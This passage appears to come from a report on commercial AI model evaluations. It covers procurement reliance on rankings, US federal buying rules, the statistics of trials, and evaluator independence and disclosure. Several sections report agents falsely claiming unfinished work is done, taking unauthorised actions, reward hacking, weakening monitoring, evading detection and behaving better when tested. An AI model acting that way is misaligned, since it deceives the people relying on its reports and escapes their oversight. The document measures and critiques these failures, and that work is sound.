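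Policymakers can check a commercial test before citing it. Promptfoo published its prompts and the few lines of code needed to run them. The committee's staff could have repeated the test in an afternoon, run the same prompts through an American model for comparison, and read a sample of the replies. The Associated Press did something similar when it took Feroot's code to two academics. The University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) relied on an outside audit in advising staff and students to remove the app, but the university's technology department first confirmed part of the audit itself.

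How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm the decision would do if the evidence were wrong. Keeping one chatbot off government phones does little harm and is easy to reverse, and employees have plenty of alternatives, so a credible warning from a security company may well be enough. A permanent ban on buying any Chinese model would go much further, covering developers that none of these companies had tested and versions that an agency could run without sending any data to China. For that decision, Congress could reasonably have waited the five months for CAISI's results, or asked for them sooner.

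## How much buyers rely on outside rankings

Large companies seem to use outside rankings mostly to decide which models to try, and then choose between those models on other grounds. A ranking can still matter a great deal, because a company won't buy a model it never considered. The evidence is thin, though. Much of it comes from surveys by investors who own shares in the suppliers, and buyers don't always do what they say in surveys.

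### From shortlist to contract

A big organisation usually buys AI in four stages. It draws up a shortlist, tries the models, reviews their security and negotiates a contract.

Outside rankings save buyers the most work in drawing up a shortlist, since few have time to try every model on the market. In a trial, staff test the shortlisted models on tasks from their own work, and published scores mainly help them decide which weaknesses to look for. The security review mostly covers the supplier's service, such as where it stores data and who can read it. Buyers look for certificates here, including FedRAMP, the US government's security authorisation for cloud services. An attack test like Cisco's could also show how easily someone could get the model to misbehave, which certificates don't cover. Rankings have little use in the contract, because a buyer can enforce a supplier's written promises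 but not an analyst's opinion.

Even a buyer that tests carefully depends on the quality of its shortlist. Suppose ten models are on the market, one is best for the job, and the buyer has time to try only the top four in a ranking. If the ranking is unrelated to the job, the best model has a 60% chance of being left off the shortlist, however well the buyer tests. A ranking that puts the best model in its top four 90% of the time cuts that chance to 10%.

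### What buyers say

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and interviewed more than two dozen buyers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The firm reported that companies increasingly used outside benchmarks such as LM Arena as "an initial filter", much as they use Gartner's Magic Quadrants for other software. Companies also ran their own benchmarks, used sets of questions with checked answers, and asked their developers for feedback. One buyer said they definitely looked at outside benchmarks but that "you still need to assess yourself."

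The article doesn't give the wording of the survey's questions, so "referencing" a benchmark could mean anything from glancing at a chart to ruling out every model below tenth place.

Andreessen Horowitz also had an interest in the finding. It had announced its investment in LMArena the month before, and a report that big companies consult LMArena is good publicity for it. The passage on benchmarks names LMArena as its only example and doesn't mention the investment. The finding may still be right, and the buyer's warning about needing to do your own assessment does little to promote LMArena.

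Few executives would tell an interviewer that they had simply bought the top-ranked model, so surveys probably overstate how much testing buyers do. Some answers suggest that neither rankings nor trials decided the purchase. Many of the executives said they bought the business version of ChatGPT because their employees already loved it. Others cared mostly about price, and one explained that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now".

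Test scores alone don't easily explain the figures for DeepSeek either. Despite R1's strong results, only 3% of the companies had a DeepSeek model in production by May 2025, compared with 23% for OpenAI's o3. DeepSeek did better among start-ups. Large companies may have acted on the security reports or been wary of any Chinese supplier. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but either would mean that many buyers ignored a strong score when they had a reason for caution.

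A poor first choice of model can be hard to undo. Wang and colleagues found that switching had become more difficult as companies built agents, because changing the model in one step can disrupt all the later ones. One leader's staff had written pages of instructions tuned to OpenAI's models. The difficulty of switching weakens the argument that experience will correct a bad ranking. However, 37% of the companies used five or more models, so many weren't depending on a single choice. The figure was 29% the previous year, but the rise could be chance, because with only 100 respondents the newer figure has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

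Surveys of market share deserve particular caution, because buyers who follow the crowd may treat them as rankings, and some are run by investors in the companies that come first. Andreessen Horowitz's third annual survey covered 100 executives at very large companies. OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models, according to The Decoder, which noted that Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, has put Anthropic first.

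Differences in method explain at least part of the gap between the two surveys. The a16z survey left out AI coding start-ups, and Anthropic's models are especially popular for coding. The two firms also measured different kinds of spending. But someone who read only one survey could easily get the wrong idea of what most companies buy.

### What purchasing records show

Government records are a better guide to behaviour, since officials often have to write down their reasons. The State Department's *Brand Name Justification* (2025) explains why officials wanted to buy an AI platform from Palantir without considering other brands. The department had asked suppliers in August 2024 to describe products that could meet its needs, and 42 responded. Officials rejected 19 for not following the instructions, 21 for missing mandatory requirements and two for failing other technical requirements. These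 rejections account for all 42 responses, yet the document then describes a detailed review of "the remaining three".

The officials relied on the suppliers' answers and on the judgement of staff who used such systems and experts from inside and outside the department, and didn't cite an analyst's ranking. They also required authorisation to handle secret data, so security helped to determine the shortlist rather than being considered only after a trial. Habit probably mattered too, since several bureaus already used Palantir's software, and the department's chatbot, which had tens of thousands of users, ran on it. Officials also praised Palantir's tool for testing the chatbot's answers, so the supplier was providing the tool used to check its own product.

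These officials may have learned of rankings in other ways. The software reseller Carahsoft hosts a sales sheet in which Palantir advertises its 2022 placements by Forrester and Gartner, and first place in a market-share study by IDC, another analyst firm. A formal justification wouldn't necessarily mention such a sheet even if everyone involved had read it, because the department had to show that no other product would meet its needs, and a high ranking doesn't show that.

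Bid protests, in which a supplier challenges a government purchase, can make more of the purchase's history public. One of the closest cases concerns email, not AI. In 2010 Google sued the Department of the Interior over a plan to buy a Microsoft email service for the whole department. *Memorandum Opinion and Order Issuing a Preliminary Injunction* (Braden, 2011) set out the background and temporarily blocked the purchase.

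Interior chose Microsoft's email software as its standard in July 2006. Its technology chief began studying a new department-wide system in late 2007, and the department consulted several outside organisations, including a leading IT research firm whose name the court removed. In October 2009 a vice president of an unnamed firm wrote that he had reviewed a project document partly to see whether it would provide "sufficient justification" for moving to a single hosted system. Another organisation the department consulted, the Cloud Security Alliance, had produced a report on the risks of cloud computing that listed Microsoft as a contributor.

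The research had some use, because whether to move to a hosted service was a newer question than which brand to buy. But Interior had preferred Microsoft for more than a year before the research began, and it seems to have wanted outside experts partly to support a plan it already had. This fits the view that people often cite evaluations after making up their minds. It also suggests that such citations can matter because an agency may need them to get its plan approved.

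Agencies value analysts' advice enough to pay for it. Naval Air Systems Command awarded Gartner a contract worth $899,999 in January 2026, which HigherGov's *Software Engineering and AI Decision Tools* (2026) lists as having no competing bidders. The US Space Force's Space Systems Command also bought Gartner's research without competition, according to the official notice *Gartner Research and Advisory Licenses and Subscription Services* (2023). Analyst firms do compete for some of this work, and *Gartner, Inc* (2020) is the Government Accountability Office's ruling on Gartner's complaint about an Army contract that had gone to Forrester. None of these records shows which advice the agencies followed, and a subscription includes much more than ranking charts.

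Gartner gives buyers mixed advice about how far to rely on its charts. It invites them on its website to use a Magic Quadrant to "Choose a technology vendor with confidence." But it also states, in a disclaimer that the software company ServiceNow prints beside its Gartner placements, that it doesn't advise anyone to select only the highest-rated suppliers.

### Rules for federal buyers

In December 2025 the US budget office told federal agencies how to check the language models they buy, and it lets suppliers provide most of the evidence. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, wrote the rules to carry out President Trump's order that models be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask every supplier for four things:

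- the policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a model card, system card or data card
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask the supplier for its own bias tests, with an explanation of the method, and its benchmark scores on qualities such as honesty and accuracy. The memorandum doesn't require an independent party to repeat the tests, but it doesn't forbid an agency from arranging this.

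Commercial evaluations can enter government purchasing through documents such as model cards. Leading developers cite Vals AI's results when they release models, so an official who asks for a model card may receive an outside company's scores, though the developer will have chosen which ones to include. Agencies often buy through resellers, which Vought acknowledged may have less information than the developer.

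The rules are stricter about contracts. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so they can end a contract if a supplier refuses to fix a violation. They must include these terms in new contracts, but need to add them to existing ones only where practicable. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that the government shouldn't leave testing to companies that benefit from the results. She points out that an April 2025 memorandum required independent evaluation when agencies buy AI, but the new one doesn't mention it. She also finds that model cards vary widely in detail. The card for xAI's Grok 4.1, for example, doesn't contain the word "bias".

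Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals and reports that they all wanted independent evaluations and wanted suppliers to disclose risks before a purchase. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had campaigned for the same things, and her article doesn't explain how she chose the interviewees or what she asked them. Still, few buyers would probably prefer to rely on the seller's word. It is less clear whether they would pay for independent tests or wait for the results.

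The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for other agencies, tests models itself. Its USAi platform lets agencies try models from several developers, and GSA promotes it as a way to measure the models' performance and find their limitations. Officials told the news site FedScoop that GSA evaluates each model three times before making it available. It checks for unsafe output such as hate speech, then checks how well the model answers questions, and also red-teams it. One official acknowledged, "You can define 'best' in any number of ways," and mentioned cost, speed, ease of use and bias.

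Central testing makes sense because a small agency can use the results without paying for a laboratory, but it can't show how well a model would do that agency's particular work. In March 2026 GSA arranged for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to help with this. According to GSA, CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and try models "within real federal workflows". If that happens, agencies will need commercial leaderboards much less.

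But a model may not have to be on USAi for agencies to buy it. FedScoop reported that Grok was still under review when it appeared to be a candidate for a major GSA deal. xAI signed a contract in September 2025 to supply Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency, but it wasn't on the list of USAi suppliers that Hickok gave the following March. OpenAI's contract cost $1. At those prices, agencies may well take whatever is on offer without comparing it with other models.

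### Who can afford a proper trial

A company's own trial can reveal differences that a general ranking doesn't show. For example, two models could tie on an index that combines many benchmarks, but on the company's own tasks one might give acceptable answers 82% of the time and the other only 65%.

If the index put both models near the top, the company could use it as a first filter but not to choose between them. The trial would also show whether even the best model is good enough, which a ranking can't show. The company's choice may not suit other buyers, since a law firm and a call centre do different work and might get opposite results.

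A trial has to be fairly large to detect such differences reliably. Suppose staff mark each answer as acceptable or not, and two models' true success rates are p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks each model has to do is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling apart two models with success rates of 82% and 65% takes about 100 tasks per model, while rates of 75% and 70% require about 1,250. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces these numbers somewhat. If each answer takes 15 minutes to mark, marking both models' answers takes 50 hours in the smaller trial and 625 hours in the larger one, or about four months of one person's work.

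At $100 an hour, marking would cost $5,000 for the smaller trial and $62,500 for the larger. A bank that spends $5 million a year on AI could easily justify either, but a dental practice with five subscriptions couldn't justify even the smaller one and would do better to read a ranking or ask another dentist. Using a model to do the marking saves money, but AI judges can mark one model more harshly than another, as some attack tests showed. A model that marks its own answers against a competitor's may also be biased.

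Companies with a lot to spend probably run their own trials of AI models, but other buyers generally don't. Many of these companies' trials may be too small to distinguish between the best two or three models.

Small buyers often avoid choosing a model. Menlo Ventures (2025) found that businesses prefer buying finished AI products to building their own, and the maker of a product usually picks the model inside it. This can work well because a specialist company can test models constantly and spread the cost over all its customers. The buyer still has to choose between products, and a ranking of the underlying models doesn't help much with that.

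Small buyers probably depend on rankings the most, but there is less evidence about them than about large buyers. Andreessen Horowitz's surveys can't show how small buyers choose, because the third covered only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and the first-filter finding came from chief information officers, a job that most small firms don't have.

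## Whether these evaluations make models look safer than they are

Many buyers use published rankings to decide which models to try, and they may well judge a model's safety the same way. They could end up thinking a model is safer or less safe than it is, because a company that sells protection gains when its readers are alarmed, and one that sells ratings to developers gains when those developers look good.

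### Two opposite pressures

If these incentives affect results, companies selling guardrails should tend to report higher attack success rates for a model than a university laboratory with nothing to sell, and evaluators paid by the model's developer should tend to report lower ones. To use invented numbers, the laboratory might report 20%, the guardrail companies 30% and the paid evaluators 12%. The comparison would be fair only if everyone used the same requests, settings and number of tries. If the gaps vanished under those conditions, the hypothesis that incentives affect results would be wrong.

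Incentives could also affect which tests a company runs. A guardrail company might honestly measure the attacks its product stops, and a ratings company the things its customers do well. Repeating their tests would give the same results, but readers would still be misled. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare what each company tests with the failures users run into.

The results so far don't fit the simple version of the hypothesis very well. Holistic AI sells software for managing AI risks, yet it gave Claude a perfect score for resisting jailbreaks. Cisco's alarming result for DeepSeek's R1 was close to what the US government later found. Promptfoo may eventually provide a better test, because its incentives changed when OpenAI agreed to buy it. If its published analyses became more favorable to OpenAI's models while its open-source tools kept finding the same faults, that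 would be good evidence for the hypothesis.

Some evaluations involve companies under both pressures. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December, alongside a list of business risks that the company wrote with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both release models. Another 24 organisations supported the work, including the model developer AI21 and the security companies Cisco and CrowdStrike. These partners also helped identify the harms that the index covers. Their interests may partly offset each other, but readers can't tell from the scores whether they do.

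### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena is a good test of the second pressure because its customers include developers. Its Alignment Index, published in October 2026, covers 27 models and 90,000 agent sessions. It counts three kinds of failure: unauthorised action, false attribution, and claiming that unfinished work is done, which Arena calls deceptive completion. Arena scores the sessions with written rubrics, an AI judge and human review.

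The rate of deceptive completion was about 10% overall and 48% in code debugging. The rate of unauthorised action was under 7%. Developers would not want to advertise these rates, so Arena evidently doesn't suppress all unfavourable findings about the industry that pays it.

However, a developer can benefit from a ranking even when every model on it fails often. If payment influenced the index, it would probably affect the order of the models more than the average failure rate. On the preliminary table, several OpenAI models were near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家. Readers can't tell from that order whether payment had any influence unless they also know what each developer spends.

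The index uses people's own work, which gives it an important advantage over most safety tests. A model that recognises an artificial test may behave better than usual, and its score will then make it look safer than it is. This is less likely when the task is a real request, such as fixing someone's spreadsheet.

The published rates might still be too low. Arena analysed one week of agent sessions and found that about 24% used no tools. An agent that only writes text has little opportunity to take an unauthorised action. If the index counts these sessions, a 7% rate across all sessions would be about 9% among those that used tools (0.07 / 0.756).

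Arena's users also supervise their agents fairly closely. They often begin by handing over a whole job, but after the first response they take back control far more often than they give up more of it. A business that leaves an agent running overnight doesn't supervise it this way. Also, a judge can catch a false claim only if something in the session record contradicts it.

The rates might instead be too high, because when most sessions are honest, even a few false accusations matter. Suppose the judge catches 90% of deceptive completions and wrongly flags 5% of honest sessions. A measured rate of 10% would then correspond to a true rate of about 6%:

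(0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.059

Human review should reduce this error, by an amount that depends on how many of the judge's decisions people check.

### How the kind of work changes the rate

An overall rate is an average over whatever the agents happened to be doing. Suppose an agent falsely claims success in 48% of debugging tasks and 6% of everything else (the 6% is invented). If debugging makes up a share d of its work, then:

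overall rate = 48% × d + 6% × (1 − d)

A model that people use for debugging in 20% of sessions would score 14.4%, while a model that behaves identically but is used for debugging in 5% of sessions would score 8.1%. The second would look much more honest only because people gave it different tasks.

Arena mostly avoids this problem when it compares models, because its agent platform randomly assigns them to sessions. Its ranking of agents' performance also gives more weight to recent sessions, because the data shift as new models join. The Alignment Index presumably benefits from the same random assignment.

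But randomisation balances only what users ask for at the start. A model that writes faulty code will create more debugging work later in the session, and so have more chances to claim falsely that it has fixed something. Part of its high rate of false claims would then come from its weak coding. Arena could check this by sorting sessions by the user's first request.

Random assignment also doesn't make the average apply to a particular buyer. Debugging made up 8.9% of the tasks in the week that Arena analysed. Putting that share into the formula gives an overall rate of 9.7%, close to the reported 10%, so the invented 6% is probably not far off. A software company that uses its agents for debugging in half of their tasks should expect a rate of about 27%. That is nearly three times the headline figure, which would make the company's agents look more honest than they are in practice.

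*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reported much more reassuring results. It examined 8,600 real transcripts, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from its authors' own work. Agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%.

The 1.8% is compatible with Arena's 48%, because it covers only severe cases and coding sessions include plenty of work besides debugging. The studies may also have distinguished optimism from deception differently. But a manager who read only one of them would form a very different opinion of coding agents depending on which one it was. The study sensibly warns against using it to compare models, because each model ran on a different, non-random set of sessions.

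### What the indexes leave out

A failure rate doesn't show how bad the failures were. An agent that skips two links on a website and says it checked them all has done something wrong, but deleting a customer database without permission is far worse. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, tries to measure severity by scoring how far each agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to avoid detection. In 25 of the cases, the agent did both to at least some degree.

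Rare failures can matter more than common ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) investigated an incident in which models under test took unsanctioned actions against real people uninvolved in the evaluation. One such case among 90,000 sessions would add about 0.001 percentage points to a failure rate.

The three failures measured by the Alignment Index also don't include misuse. A model could finish every task honestly and stay within its instructions while helping a user commit fraud. Arena began to measure misuse separately on 3 December 2026 with a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models, described in 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each model every request five times in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models judged whether the answers helped.

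The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, and they complied more often with requests for help with scams (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%). Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% of runs, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%.

When Arena counted a request as successful if any of the five runs worked, the average success rate rose to 28.8%. If each run had an independent 15% chance of success, the rate would have been 56% (1 − 0.85^5). The most likely reason for the difference is that models almost always refuse some requests and almost always grant others. A model with a low average may therefore still be unsafe nearly every time on some requests.

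Arena has so far tested only models that anyone can download, but it plans to test closed models by the same method. Its first alarming results therefore left out GPT, Claude and Gemini, whose developers have the most money to spend on evaluations. This could look like favoring potential customers, but there may be a harmless reason for testing open models first, and their makers can be customers too. The results for closed models will be more informative, especially if outsiders have tested the same models.

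Artificial Analysis leaves out different things. Its Safety Index combines five tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The index gives more weight to refusals and concentrates on harmful requests that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

The scope of Artificial Analysis's Safety Index is reasonable for a start, but narrower than the name suggests. The company deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. It intends to add them later. Until then, a model could manipulate its users and still lead the index, and a hospital would learn little from a high score about whether a model would keep patients' records private.

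The index also tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open models without any safety filters. Someone trying to misuse the models would probably use them the same way. But if a company intends to add filters to an open model, this method makes the model look less safe than it would be in use.

### Two headlines about one tracker

The same set of test results can reassure or alarm people, depending on which ones a journalist chooses. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of test results that covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private.

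Two news stories that appear to be about this tracker gave opposite impressions. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wrote in TechRadar that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were "far less likely to cheat", under the subtitle "The end of reward hacking?" Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, emphasised that the models differed widely and that open ones did worst.

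Reward hacking means meeting the literal requirements of a task by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that scores the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

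The reassuring headline is therefore accurate about those two companies, but the contrast between 0.8% and 62.8% exaggerates their lead. Flash is Google's line of smaller, cheaper models. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, which makes Astra's advantage about tenfold instead of nearly eightyfold. Another, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6%, so reward hacking hasn't ended.

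Even a score of 0.8% could matter a great deal to some customers. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model would get 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. That would be a serious problem for a company whose work resembled that scenario.

The point quoted in TechRadar's headline, that cheating on unimportant tasks is a warning about important ones, is sensible. But good behavior on unimportant tasks doesn't show that a model will behave well on important ones, where it might have more access or more to gain. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reproduces an exchange in which an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" agreed that low rates of cheating aren't the same as alignment. He still thought that Astra was in a real sense more aligned than an earlier OpenAI model.

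The alarming headline also has some support. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, people trying to break the models succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, and 11.4% on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, has a very high rate of cheating, so buyers can't assume closed models are safe.

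Commercial interests probably don't explain why the same two developers come out ahead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, also found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held up best among the four models it tested. Both findings only compare models, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the best models are safe.

### Safety scores and general capability

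A model can also look safer because it has become more capable. In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. One was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat falsehoods. A model that knows more tends to answer more of the questions correctly, even if it is no more honest. A developer can then present gains in capability as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing".

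They found an exception in MACHIAVELLI, a test of unethical and power-seeking behaviour in text-based games, on which more capable models tended to do worse. The problem therefore depends on the test. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) also cites a more recent benchmark, MASK, on which honesty did not correlate with general capability.

Petrova and Burden work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios in which good behaviour had some drawback. In one, a user with a flawed business plan mentions their experience at a start-up accelerator, and the test is whether the model sticks to its criticism. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

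Models that did well in one category, such as honesty, tended to do well in the others. Petrova and Burden conclude that there is a general alignment factor, like the general factor psychologists find in intelligence tests. This factor correlated at 0.72 with Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to the research summary site Failure First. Squaring the correlation gives 0.52, so differences in capability account statistically for about half of the differences in alignment.

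That estimate is rough. If all 24 models went into the calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.45 to 0.87, so capability could account for anything from 20% to 76% of the variation. The correlation also doesn't show that capability causes good behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI may spend more than their competitors on both. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came seventh, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter too.

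The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, may have contributed to the pattern. Claude models finished first, second and fourth. Petrova and Burden found negligible favouritism, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with human raters' scores on 50 scenarios. But the judge and the humans rarely picked out the same faults, and their agreement was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect. If the judge was partly responding to how polished an answer seemed, capable models would have done better in every category, which would have produced both a general factor and a correlation with capability.

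Newer models aren't always safer, either. Intelligibberish's *Newer AI Models Are Becoming Less Safe, Not More* (2026) describes a study by Ford, Van Doren and Dix that collected 82,000 harm ratings for eight models from two generations. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were more vulnerable to attack than their predecessors. This is compatible with Claude's high ranking by Petrova and Burden, because they also found that resistance to attacks was a weakness in every family of models. The leading models handled scenarios about harmful content so easily that their scores hardly differed. An index mostly containing such scenarios would make almost every leading model look safe.

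One remedy is to show safety and capability together, as Artificial Analysis does in charts that plot its Safety Index against its Intelligence Index. Readers can then compare the safety of models with similar intelligence, which helps them judge whether a developer has worked on safety. The model's actual behaviour matters more to a buyer, who benefits when a model avoids mistakes, whether because of safety work or because it is more capable.

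How much a good safety score should reassure a buyer depends on how often unsafe models get one too. Suppose that 30% of models are unsafe for the buyer's purpose, and that 95% of the safe ones pass a test. If 70% of the unsafe models also pass because they are capable, the chance that a passing model is unsafe is

(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 24%

The buyer has learned very little, since the chance that the model was unsafe was 30% before the test. If only 20% of the unsafe models passed, the chance that a passing model was unsafe would fall to about 8%. A buyer who sees only which models passed can't tell how many unsafe ones pass each test, and could easily trust both tests equally.

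## Proposed rules for independence and disclosure

Reformers have proposed four main remedies: requiring evaluators to disclose more, taking the choice of evaluator away from the company under test, regulating evaluators, and having governments run the tests. Each remedy changes a different part of an evaluator's incentive to skew a result. For example, disclosure makes skewed results more likely to be detected, while having an outside body pick the evaluator removes most of the reward for skewing them.

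Most of the proposals concern safety checks on the largest developers, and they often fit public leaderboards and analysts' charts poorly.

### Disclosure and operating standards

Some evaluators have already written a standard for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025 as a checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum.

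AEF-1 is meant to stop developers from controlling an evaluation by limiting what the evaluator can see and do. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least the freedom to ask the model any question, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power, and they must decide for themselves what to test and how to present the results. Other rules cover recusal and fees that depend on the findings. Anyone who directly owns shares in the company being tested, or whose immediate family does, should not take part in the evaluation.

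The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It rules out evaluators that leading developers own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. Several commercial evaluators would probably fail this test if it applied to them. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, Scale AI sells training data, and Arena sells evaluations to developers whose models appear on its public leaderboard.

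A ban on contingent pay would not guarantee an evaluator's independence. Even if Arena charged every developer the same price whatever the result, its future income could still depend on keeping them happy.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 has other gaps. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so a developer could offer an evaluator a well-paid post halfway through the work. Evaluators may also treat a developer leniently to keep their access for future evaluations, which a checklist for a single evaluation can't prevent. He adds that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns them but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. If he is right, Promptfoo could evaluate Anthropic's models while under OpenAI's control and still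 meet the standard.

Bak-Coleman's complaint about donors is harder to answer. Non-profit evaluators often take charitable money to avoid depending on developers, but AEF-1 lets those donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he also traces how people move between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. For example, the head of Guidelight, a Forum member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties are worth disclosing, though they are not evidence that anyone changed a result.

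Disclosing methods would cure a different fault, which is that readers often can't tell what a score means. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its Open LLM Leaderboard had been rejecting correct answers to a mathematics test because of their formatting. It rescored 3,751 submissions. The average on that test rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, although no model had changed. tairc, in *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, uses this case to argue that every ranking should come with a record of the exact model version, the test procedure, the scoring method, the uncertainty, the computing resources used and the risks left unmeasured. (The article itself credits *The Leaderboard Illusion* to the wrong authors.)

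For Arena scores, disclosing how many versions a developer tested privately would also help, because readers could then allow for the luck in picking the best of several scores.

Full disclosure would ruin some tests, because developers could train on the questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends publishing the method, the model's configuration and the uncertainty, but withholding details that would enable misuse or undermine the evaluation. This advice is sensible, and it supports Vals AI's use of secret tests. But it also gives careless evaluators an excuse, since readers can't check whether the secrecy is necessary. tairc partly addresses this problem by recommending that evaluators state what they have withheld and how that limits the result.

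A bigger objection is that people who repeat a score often leave out its footnotes, as a congressional committee's press release did with Promptfoo's 85% figure for DeepSeek.

People who trust the market could accept most of these rules, since Arena already publishes its margins of error and its ranking code. Disclosure should also suit people who think evaluations have little influence, because it is inexpensive and helps buyers who use rankings to shortlist models. It would not satisfy scholars of auditing, because disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it.

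### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues explain how companies could pay for evaluations without any say in who carries them out. The evaluators would be the licensed bodies they call independent verification organisations. A law would make companies pay fees in advance into a common fund. An oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a fund administrator, housed in that body but governed separately, would choose among them:

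1. Evaluators bid for a job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
2. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects bids that lack the necessary expertise or security, then compares the costs of the rest.
3. If several evaluators qualify, the administrator rotates the work or holds a competition under published rules.
4. The company can object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.
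5. The administrator pays at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection, whatever the findings.

Under this system, developers could no longer award the next contract, so evaluators would not be rewarded for pleasing them. Evaluators also wouldn't earn more by finding more failures, which would reduce the temptation to alarm people. The trial in Gujarat is the best evidence that such a system works, although the researchers there also repeated some of the auditors' readings. Kalkar and colleagues include a similar check, a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

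This kind of funding has precedents. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, and the agency still decides whether to approve the drugs. Meta voluntarily funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover the board's first six years, but the board depends on Meta to add more money. A compulsory fee avoids this reliance on voluntary contributions.

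The main danger is capture, in which a body set up to oversee an industry comes to serve it. An evaluator that offends one developer can now look for work from another, but under this plan an evaluator that offended the administrator could lose all its official work. Anyone who influenced the administrator would therefore influence the whole field. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping companies and evaluators out of the administrator's governance, having outsiders audit its accounts each year, and having a publicly accountable body approve its budget.

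These safeguards don't solve the shortage of independent evaluators. Many qualified evaluators share professional and social networks with the developers' staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that shared ideas about AI's risks could produce a "monoculture", which would weaken scrutiny even if nobody had a financial conflict. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends rotating evaluators so that they don't become too familiar with a developer. Rotation should help, but less if the evaluators are a few dozen people who all know each other.

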